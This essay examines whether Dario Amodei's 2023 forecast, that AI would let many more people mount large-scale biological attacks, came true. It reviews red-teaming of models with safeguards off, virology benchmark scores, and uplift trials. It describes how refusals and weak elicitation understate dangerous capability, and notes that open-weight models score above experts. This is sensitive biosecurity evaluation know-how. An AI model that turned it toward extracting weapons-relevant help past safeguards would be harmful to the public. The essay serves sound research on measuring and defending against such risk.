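# Judging the forecast that AI will let more people carry out large-scale biological attacks

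## The 2023 forecast and the terms needed to judge it

Biological weapons use microorganisms such as bacteria and viruses to cause disease or death. Governments have built them before; Japan turned diseases into weapons during the Second World War, according to a Belfer Center policy brief. Few people have the skills to make such weapons, which has helped to protect the public. Since 2023, AI developers, governments and specialists in biosecurity (the prevention of accidental or deliberate outbreaks) have argued over whether large language models, the general-purpose AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will erode that protection. These models can explain a scientific paper or help a student work out why an experiment failed, and the worry is that they could give the same help to someone who wants to start an epidemic.

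On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, told a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI systems might, within two to three years, enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. That period has ended, so we can now ask how much of the forecast came true. The answer depends on which version of the forecast we judge, because he gave more than one.

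### What Amodei told the senators

The hearing covered rules for AI in general, and Amodei testified beside two academic computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he focused his opening remarks on the misuse of biology, which Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts. He said that certain steps in making a biological weapon depend on specialised knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI tools of mid-2023 could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from rapid growth in computing power and better algorithms, he saw a substantial risk that the systems he expected in two to three years would fill in every missing piece, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks".

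The text he submitted for the same hearing, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), is more careful in two places. He attached a condition to the risk, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He also described the result as a wider range of actors "with the technical capability" to conduct an attack, which leaves open whether any of them would conduct one.

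His answers to the senators' questions varied in strength. He once spoke of biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is a stronger claim than saying there is a substantial risk. Near the end he restated the condition, warning of "a really bad time" if nothing restrained what people can do with AI systems. Published accounts also differed. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported a plain prediction that malicious actors could use AI to help develop such weapons within two or three years, whereas the Belfer Center brief kept the phrase about technical capability.

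The written wording is fairer to judge, since Amodei had time to choose it, but its condition about safeguards makes it harder to score. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers and vetting its users. Developers, including Anthropic, did later add them. If no AI-assisted attack takes place, the models may have become dangerous and the safeguards may have worked, or the models may never have become dangerous. Telling these cases apart requires testing models with their safeguards switched off. The condition also applies to more than any one company. Amodei told the senators that a developer can alter a model it hosts or cut off a user, but loses that power once it releases the model for anyone to run.

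He put no number on "substantial risk". The phrase could mean a one in ten chance or a six in ten chance, and a single outcome would refute neither. The claim that AI would fill in *all* the missing pieces sets a more demanding standard, because a model that helps with most steps but fails at a crucial one does not meet it.

Counting two to three years from the July 2023 hearing gives a window from July 2025 to July 2026. When Senator Josh Hawley asked what Congress should do first, Amodei named 2025 and 2026 as the years to aim at, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". A trial with a model from 2023 or 2024 can provide some evidence about the trend, but the forecast was about later models.

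In 2026, still within the forecast window, Amodei described the danger as very near but did not say that it had arrived. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that language models were approaching the knowledge needed for the whole process, or might already have it. He thought that, without safeguards, they were probably close to being useful to someone with a science or engineering degree in a field other than biology. In June, a month before the window closed, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" the threats to computer security that had already appeared.

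### What Anthropic published and what it held back

Anthropic published a short account of its tests, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the day after the hearing. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning Claude through a private interface, without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to the public version. The model seldom gave accurate, expert-level answers in most areas, but it often did in some. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Anthropic judged the added danger to be "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It listed a comparison between a language model and a search engine among the experiments still to run. This was a large gap, because the testimony rested on the idea that the important knowledge was not on Google.

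Anthropic kept the other details private. Amodei told the senators that he would describe the findings at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered any of them a confidential briefing. He added that officials who had already been briefed found the results disquieting. *How to solve AI biosecurity* repeats a second-hand account of a White House briefing in the spring of 2023, to which the biochemist and former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande brought a box of test tubes. Anthropic declined to comment further on the experiments for Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* cites several published studies by name, but for Anthropic's results it refers only to "statements from Anthropic".

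Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, had done the testing for Anthropic, and in December 2023 he disclosed part of the method to a Senate forum in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023). His team put each of several dozen questions to the models at least ten times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question correctly some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. The team then tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year before, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande wrote that the study would probably have concluded that the risk was low if it had taken place a year earlier.

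That comparison is the closest thing to a public basis for Amodei's extrapolation. It supports the direction of the trend, but outsiders could not tell how steep the rise was or how much knowledge the models still lacked, because neither Casagrande nor Anthropic published scores. One year of improvement is also a short period from which to project two or three more years.

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, since a list of the most important questions, with graded answers, would help the people the company wanted to stop. But readers who could not see the questions, grading or scores could not check the conclusion, and could only decide how far to trust the people who drew it.

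### The developer as a witness

A developer like Anthropic has advantages in assessing this risk because it sees its models before anyone else does, can test them with the safeguards off, and can compare them with older versions. Amodei made this argument in his written testimony, saying that work at the frontier puts a company in a position "to see ahead and warn about risks".

Anthropic had money at stake. Under questioning from Hawley, Amodei agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment by Google, for at least a tenth of the company, sounded broadly correct. The Indianapolis Business Journal pointed out that Amodei, unlike the two professors beside him, ran an AI company, and that it had tried to present itself as a more careful alternative to Big Tech. A warning about dangerous AI suits that image and also advertises the product's power. The warning also supported Amodei's request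 for mandatory safety tests, which a well-funded company can afford more easily than a small one.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made this accusation openly in October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted his charge that the company was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Amodei replied with a public statement about Anthropic's work with the US government, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), and the company continued to argue for a national standard. The investor Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sacks repeated the charge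 in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

Some evidence counts against the accusation. Amodei told the Senate in writing that rigorous testing might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. In 2026 he wrote that the filters Anthropic later built to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models and cut into its margins. Rivals have since expressed similar concerns. The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft joined him in a warning to Congress in June 2026, as Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) reported. A month later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the industry's leaders as voicing such fears in private, and more carefully in public. Their agreement makes it less plausible that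 one company was manoeuvring against the others, though large developers could still share an interest in rules that burden small ones.

The motives of the people giving a warning don't settle whether it is true, but the argument over them shows why evidence is needed from people with less to gain. When Bengio was asked at the hearing about access to social media data, he called academic researchers "a very good yardstick", because many have no commercial ties and they have reputations to keep. In 2023 the main outsider to comment on Anthropic's study was Casagrande, whose firm Anthropic had hired.

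### What outside evidence has to measure

The central quantity is *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use, usually the internet. OpenAI made this a design principle for its own tests, reasoning that the risk from AI lies in what it adds to existing resources. A chatbot that repeats a paragraph from a textbook gives no uplift to anyone who owns the book, even if the text is alarming. Measuring uplift therefore requires a *control group* of participants who attempt the same task without the model.

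Reporting uplift only as a ratio can mislead, because the same ratio can describe very different success rates. In an invented example, 2 people in 100 finish a task with the internet alone, and 6 in 100 finish it with a model as well. The success rate triples, but 94 in 100 still fail. If the figures were 30 and 90, the rate would also triple, but most people with the model would succeed. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. What that means for public safety depends on how likely success was without a model.

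Uplift also depends on who receives it. Because the forecast was that many more people could carry out attacks, the most relevant recipient is the *novice*, a person with little or no laboratory experience. The novices in uplift studies are often science students. Some of the knowledge they lack is published, and the rest is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the example of subtle visual cues that a practised worker uses to judge how a reaction is progressing.

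Biosecurity scholars doubt the forecast mainly because of tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, told Semafor that such knowledge matters a great deal in biology because the raw material is so fragile. She thinks a model might one day replace some of the experts' work, but not the wisdom that comes from working in a laboratory. Anthropic answers that a capable model, unlike a website, can respond immediately when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong, and might pass on know-how that was once hard to get. Only trials in real laboratories can settle the disagreement.

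Most of the relevant knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning it can be used for both legitimate research and causing harm. In Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher gave the standard example that information used to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon. A high score on a biology test therefore doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and a safeguard that blocked every question about viruses would also block legitimate medical questions.

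Studies also differ in whether participants use a model with safeguards. In its planning trials, Anthropic gave people a version of Claude without safeguards to see the most the model could do. Those results are directly relevant to the condition in Amodei's written forecast. A trial with the public version, which has safeguards, measures the help an ordinary user would get.

The forecast largely leaves out biological AI models. Pannu (2025), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, distinguished these models, which are trained on biological sequences, structures and images, from language models, which learn from text and pictures made by people. A well-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Users have to know what to ask of such a tool and what to do with its output, so experts are likely to benefit first, whereas Amodei's argument was about guidance that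 non-experts could follow. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists suggested to Semafor that a tool tuned for biology could pose a higher risk than a general chatbot, but conceded that the physical work would remain very difficult. The distinction is less clear when a language model operates a biological design tool for the user. Even so, progress in protein design is not in itself evidence that chatbots are making novices dangerous.

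### The chain from better models to mass harm

In one sentence of his opening remarks, Amodei linked AI systems that fill in missing pieces to many more actors carrying out attacks. That link depends on several separate claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Models improve at biology | Scores of successive models on the same fixed set of questions (a benchmark) |
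| Models supply the knowledge that people are missing | Questioning of models by experts, set against what a search engine turns up |
| People succeed with that help | Trials with a control group, on paper, on a computer and in a laboratory |
| More people become able to carry out an attack | Trials with novices across the whole range of tasks, and estimates of how many people were able before |
| Some of them try | The history of past attackers, and recorded misuse of AI |
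| An attempt causes mass harm | Records of past attacks and outbreaks, and models of how disease spreads |

Anthropic's evidence in 2023 covered how models were improving and what knowledge they could supply. Amodei extended the claim in writing to the number of people able to mount an attack, and in speech to the attacks themselves.

Evidence that a model helps novices with weapons-related tasks does not establish that it enables them to carry out an attack. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small trial in which a model gave novices some uplift on such tasks. The best plan from a participant using the model still contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Even a sound plan would not have shown that its author could carry it out, since they might have lacked the materials, hands-on skill or persistence.

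Predicting attempts from ability requires an argument about motives, which Amodei gave in 2026. He argued that the people able to release a plague have tended to be highly trained, with careers to lose and little wish to kill, while those who want to kill at random have mostly lacked the training. AI could give them the ability. He thought the best objection was that they might not want such a weapon, because it could infect them, is hard to aim, and takes months of work, for which most disturbed people lack the patience. Amodei said he would bet against an attack happening as soon as it became widely possible, but he still considered the risk serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

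An attempted attack may fall far short of mass harm. Amodei did not define "large-scale". In a survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Axios reported in July 2026, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. It is hard to predict whether a given release would cause harm near that scale. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Semafor that virologists cannot reliably predict the impact of each new COVID-19 strain, despite intense study worldwide.

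The conclusion holds only if all six claims do, so doubt about any of them makes it less likely. If, for illustration, each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. Someone can therefore find each claim probable and still find the conclusion improbable. It would still deserve attention, because even a small chance of a million deaths can justify a good deal of precaution. The six claims also leave out one route to harm. Casagrande found that models could help experienced scientists too, on matters outside their formal training, so AI could make an attack more likely or more deadly without greatly increasing the number of people able to attempt one.

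## Checking the trend in what AI models know about biology

Amodei extrapolated his forecast from growth rates that he gave the Senate in his written testimony. He proposed roughly measuring an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of 2 to 5 each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

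He left the multiplication to his readers. A doubling every two years is growth of about 1.41 times a year (the square root of 2), so his estimates combine as follows:

- at the slow end, 2 × 1.41 × 2, or about 5.7 times a year
- at the fast end, 5 × 2 × 2, or 20 times a year

These rates compound to total growth of between 32 and 400 times after two years, and between about 180 and 8,000 times after three. Even the lowest figure implied a very large change. But the highest figure for the forecast period is 250 times the lowest, so a reader who accepted all his estimates still could not have predicted how powerful the models of 2025 and 2026 would be.

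### Why growth in computing does not predict particular skills

The product measures the resources used to train a model. Training with 400 times the resources does not produce 400 times as much knowledge of virology, and Amodei gave no formula for converting resources into knowledge. His projection that AI systems would become "much better at science and engineering" was a judgement based on how earlier models had improved as their training resources grew.

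AI models also gain different biology skills at different times. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that a model first outscored biology PhDs on open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024. In mid-2024, a model first beat experts at working out why an experiment had failed. Models did not beat experts on troubleshooting questions that included laboratory photographs until mid-2025. About 18 months separated the first result from the last, although the same growth in computing was behind all three.

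A model's knowledge of biology also depends on the data its developer trains it on. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where they work, gave AI companies lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of training data. The lists influenced the design of several frontier models. A company that filters its data could train a larger model with less knowledge of those topics than its smaller predecessor.

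To check the forecast, we need to measure the skills themselves, which is what benchmarks do. If we give models from 2023, 2024 and 2026 the same test under the same conditions, the change in their scores shows how fast that skill is improving. Casagrande's team privately made this kind of comparison in 2023, covering about a year of progress. Public benchmarks now cover more than three years.

### How the main tests work

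The most important test for this debate is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. Its original version has 322 questions, many with images. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, each question presents an experimental scenario, and the test-taker must work out what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions to test practical knowledge that is hard to find on the web. The test covers dual-use laboratory methods but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

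The human baseline is 22.1 percent, the average score of expert virologists who answered questions in their own sub-areas with access to the internet (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI).

The scoring rule partly explains why the experts scored so low. In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model earns credit only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024.

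The rule also widens the gap between good and very good answers. Suppose every question had six statements and a person had the same independent chance of judging each one correctly. A score of 22 percent would then mean judging about 78 percent of the statements correctly, and 59 percent would mean about 92 percent. The higher score is more than two and a half times the lower one, though both would require judging most statements correctly. Strict marking is still reasonable for laboratory work, where one wrong belief can ruin an experiment.

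The research organisation FutureHouse built LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) to find out whether AI systems could be useful assistants in biology research. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as interpreting figures, working with DNA sequences and finding mistakes in experimental protocols. Biology researchers also answered the questions to provide a human comparison. Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative about biological risk. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general, and its protocol questions use public protocols with artificial errors, which may not resemble the errors that people make. They also noted that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

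### The scores since 2023

In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most public biology tests. By June 2025 they clearly outscored the experts on most, according to Ho and Berg, who charted results from eleven biology and chemistry tests. Much of their data came from a 2025 study by Lenni Justen, who tested successive models on eight biology benchmarks. The tests ranged from textbook questions to the design of cloning experiments, so the rise does not depend on one organisation's choice of questions.

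Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude models had gone from below the expert baseline on VCT to comfortably above it within a year. Scores have kept rising. SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shortly before its release in April 2026 and found that it outscored every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave a still higher score. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) added results for 13 *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

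| Model | When reported | VCT score | Expert average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Model from late 2025 | 48% | 22.1% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5 (before release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 45% | 22.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 47% | 22.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 56% | 22.1% | Anthropic |
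| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 59% | 22.1% | Anthropic |
| GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model) | November 2026 | 56.4% | 21.1% | Reflection AI |

Small differences in this table mean little. Anthropic reports the highest score from several versions of Opus 5, including one without safeguards, whereas SecureBio averages at least ten runs of a single version. Reflection AI used only the 107 text questions from a revised VCT, released in July 2026, on which experts averaged 21.1 percent. If we treat those 107 questions as a random sample of all the questions virologists might have written, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. That makes the ranking of the top few models uncertain, but they score more than 30 points above the experts.

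Open-weight models now score about as well on the text questions as the best closed models do on the full test. This is directly relevant to the condition about safeguards in Amodei's forecast.

SecureBio has also built three private tests. One covers routine molecular biology, another practical work with human pathogens of particular concern, and the third, World Class Biology, covers knowledge that only a few leading experts have. GPT-5.5 outscored the human experts on all three. Reflection AI found that all 13 open-weight models beat the expert reference scores on the first two. On World Class Biology, where the model has to write out its answers, the best of them scored 47.9 percent, while biologists with PhDs averaged below 14 percent.

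### What the UK government's tests add

The UK AI Security Institute's results are a useful check on the developers' claims because the institute writes its own questions, keeps them private, and does not sell AI models. It published its main findings in December 2025, and they were still in the news in October 2026, when EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) cited them after a speech by the head of Britain's domestic security service.

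The institute's biology test has more than 280 open-ended questions about experimental design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Experts scored 38 percent, while the best models scored roughly 23 percent in 2022 and roughly 61 percent in 2025. On the questions about failed experiments, experts scored 44 percent and the best models a little over 80 percent.

Models had also begun to write usable laboratory protocols by late 2024. The UK AI Security Institute graded these protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that something essential was missing. It then had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check the grades, which few tests of models do. However, language models did most of the grading, and the institute says it is still working on how to validate these automated graders.

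The models had more trouble with other tasks, such as designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that is a standard tool of genetic engineering. The models of 2025 could find the necessary information in online databases, even from vague instructions, but they struggled to complete a design from start to finish. This matters for a forecast about filling in *all* the missing pieces, because a person who relies on the model may be unable to spot or fix a step it got wrong. But the finding is a year old, and models have improved a good deal since.

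In mid-2026, Anthropic gave its models a harmless research project. Each had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one protein involved in muscle growth but not to a very similar one. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Claude Opus 5 tried twice. It produced 17 unranked designs on one attempt and none on the other, because it got stuck checking its own work. Yet Opus 5 had the higher VCT score. Three runs are too few to rank the two models, but they show that a score on short questions may be a poor predictor of performance on a long project.

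### How a rising score can mislead

A benchmark trend can go wrong in several ways, some of which make the danger look greater than it is and others smaller.

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. On a chart, the scores climb steeply and then flatten. A saturated test is therefore likely to understate recent gains, and someone who looks only at the flat part may conclude that progress has stopped. Ho and Berg judged two of the three public benchmarks that developers cited most often in their biological risk assessments largely saturated by June 2025. The exception was VCT.

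In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed benchmark tasks for the RAND Corporation using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Many of the tasks no longer provided any information about the newest models. Among those that did, recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that experts think are relevant to real-world risk. An average over all the tasks would understate those gains because it would include questions that every recent model answers correctly.

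If a test's questions and answers leak into a model's training data, the model can repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. This makes the model look more capable than it is. A sharp drop in its score on new questions of the same type is a sign that this has happened. Old public tests are the most likely to have leaked.

Leaked test questions probably don't explain most of the trend, because models also outscore experts on the private questions of SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute. Private questions could still leak, however. Mueller and Donoughe note that SecureBio licenses its tests to several frontier developers, so outsiders have to trust those companies to keep the questions out of their training data.

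A model may score low on a test because it lacks the knowledge or because of weak *elicitation*, which means the testers failed to draw out its best performance. Refusals are the clearest example. SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent of the questions about human pathogens, which would cap its score at 65 percent if refusals counted as wrong answers. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of them, so a chart of raw scores would place it far below the experts, even though it did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered.

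Even trivial details of a test can affect a model's score. Reflection AI noticed that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the marking program treat clear answers as missing. The company removed the sign before marking. After the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model, the model's computer security score rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

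Weak elicitation makes models look safer than they are. Someone determined to misuse a model might spend far longer on it than the testers did, and the institute acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate what models can do. Switching off refusals removes only one source of error. Anthropic, which tests versions of its models without safeguards, still describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "a challenging and error-prone process", even for experienced researchers.

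Whether a model scores "better than experts" depends on which experts took the test and how many questions each answered. SecureBio often gives an expert only part of a test. On World Class Biology, the only person GPT-5.5 did not outscore had answered just two questions. Scores from so few answers vary a lot by chance, so a baseline built on them can be too high or too low.

The baseline also depends on which experts are chosen. The UK AI Security Institute set its baselines with PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", which could include someone with four years' experience in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know less about laboratory technique than a practising biologist, which would lower the baseline and let models pass it sooner. VCT has a more demanding baseline, because its virologists answered questions in their own specialities. With a somewhat better panel of experts, models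 would probably still lead on VCT, where they are more than 30 points ahead, but the exact month in which they overtook the experts might change.

Test writers prefer questions with one clear answer because a computer can mark thousands of them. Someone working in a laboratory has no list of possible answers to choose from. They have to notice that something is wrong, decide what to ask, and judge whether the reply makes sense. A model's score on short questions with clear answers therefore tends to overstate how much practical help it gives.

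*LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, makes the tasks more realistic by replacing multiple choice with open answers and requiring models to find or read the relevant documents themselves. Scores fell for every model in every group of tasks, by 26 to 46 percent depending on the model. Some of the apparent research skill on the older test may have been skill at choosing among listed answers, although the newer tasks are also harder in other ways.

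These errors don't fully cancel out. Leaks and artificial questions make models look more skilled than they are, while refusals and poor testing make them look less skilled. Saturation mostly affects the slope of the trend, by hiding improvement once scores are high. As a result, the direction of the trend is much more certain than its speed, and the date when models overtook experts is known only to within several months.

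### What the scores say about the forecast

The first claim in the chain behind Amodei's forecast, that models are improving at biology, is well supported. Scores rose on tests from several organisations with different methods, including private tests and tests run by a government, and the rise was large compared with any of the errors above. Models had already passed the expert baseline on VCT by mid-2025, before the forecast window opened that July.

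The second claim, that models can supply knowledge people are missing, has good but incomplete support. In 2023, Anthropic had not yet compared models with a search engine, and VCT offers an indirect version of that comparison. The experts who took it could search the internet but averaged only 22.1 percent, so the best models now provide correct answers that specialists with a search engine often failed to find. But the test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so it can't show whether models know every step an attacker would need. Models' difficulties with plasmid design and long projects are reasons to doubt that they could reliably fill every gap.

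Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little danger, while a model that does well may or may not add much. The results therefore gave some reassurance while models were failing the tests, as most did in early 2023. Now that models pass, the results no longer give that reassurance, and further gains of a few points add little evidence either way. Ho and Berg concluded that developers' assessments as a whole, of which benchmarks were the most common part, made it plausible that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but gave no strong evidence of it.

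A model-only test cannot establish the third claim, that people succeed with the model's help, because no person uses the model's answers during the test. A novice might ask the wrong question, believe a wrong answer, or understand the right one and lack the manual skill to act on it. VCT covers some tacit knowledge that an experienced virologist can put into words when asked, but it can't test manual skill or a trained eye. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran the trial with human participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* because better benchmark scores had left it unclear whether novices do any better with a model than with the internet alone. Mueller and Donoughe of SecureBio, which built VCT, also call it "an open question" how performance on benchmarks translates into changes in real-world risk.

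## Measuring how much AI helps people plan and solve problems on a computer

In some uplift trials, participants work entirely at a computer, with or without an AI model, and hand in a plan, a protocol, code or a set of answers. Two trials published in January 2024 found no statistically significant advantage from AI. Trials with newer models have found large advantages, though the participants still made serious mistakes.

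### What makes a trial trustworthy

In a good trial, researchers randomly choose which participants get the model. If participants could choose, the most skilled computer users might all pick the AI group, and their skill would look like help from the model. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, but it does so reliably only in large groups. With ten people in each group, one gifted participant can noticeably shift the group's average.

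An internet-only control group has become harder to set up now that search engines show AI-written answers. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search setting that leaves those answers out, and Anthropic now measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. People in a control group may also cheat, so OpenAI had a supervisor watch the screens of its expert participants.

To test a model's full ability, researchers need a version without safeguards, which not all of them can get. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI companies can test unreleased or modified models but have a stake in the outcome, while universities and non-profit organisations are more independent but may not get access to those models.

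Graders should not know which participants had AI, because knowing could sway their marks. OpenAI withheld this information from its graders, but the style of an answer can still reveal it. Zhang and colleagues found that people with AI wrote longer answers with more step-by-step lists. Participants always know which group they are in, and those with AI may try harder or feel more confident because they know they have it.

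Most of these trials are small, partly because they are expensive and partly because each trial teaches more people about a dangerous subject. OpenAI limited the number of participants for both reasons. It also based each task on a different biological agent so that nobody would learn one complete process.

### The first results, from the models of 2023

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran a trial for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, and each team wrote a plan for one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. Four biology experts and four security experts scored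 the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with AI averaged 3.30. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans reached the satisfactory range.

With only 12 teams, however, the trial could have missed a real effect. The published scores give a margin of error of about one point either way, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The models' safeguards were also on, and one model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary web searches.

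RAND also ran three extra teams, whose results suggest that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had AI. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models had access to a model but produced the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15. A team of language-model specialists scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this to its careful reading of published research. The graders also did not hold their formal discussion for that team, a step that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

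OpenAI's trial was larger, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as the internet. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks in a session of up to five hours.

Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it. For students, the difference was 0.25 points. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that the differences were not statistically significant. The model didn't save people time or make the tasks feel easier.

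The experts seemed to gain more than the students, but OpenAI gave the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students used the standard version and lost time to its refusals. The trial therefore can't show whether AI helped experts more than beginners, which matters for a forecast that many more people will become dangerous.

### The argument over OpenAI's statistics

OpenAI's conclusion depended on how it tested the scores for statistical significance. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. More comparisons make a false alarm more likely. With ten independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons, so the threshold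 for each of ten tests would be 0.5 percent.

After OpenAI applied this correction, none of its comparisons were statistically significant. In a footnote, it acknowledged that a single test of total accuracy, which would need no correction, would have been significant.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the single test was the right one. He wrote that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible effects without a clear idea of what they will find, whereas OpenAI had set out to test only whether a language model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI's mistake was probably honest, but that it understated the risk.

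Marcus was right about the main question, and OpenAI partly conceded the point. It wrote that standard methods guard against false alarms, while in this field missing a real danger could do far more harm. His supporting evidence was weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few strong participants could have raised the group's results on all of them. He also noted that four of 25 experts succeeded on one task with GPT-4, against one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, the group using it would still get at least four of those five successes about 17 percent of the time.

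GPT-4 probably gave experts a small amount of help. The size of the effect matters more than whether it was statistically significant, but nobody knew how many extra points would make the public less safe. The scoring rule also made the size harder to interpret. Walsh noted that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew almost nothing.

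In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued that the published evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological attacks. They compared four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. The earliest had no comparison group that used only the internet. RAND and OpenAI found no significant uplift, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not publish enough detail for others to assess it. The same contractor, Casagrande's Gryphon Scientific, took part in the three later studies.

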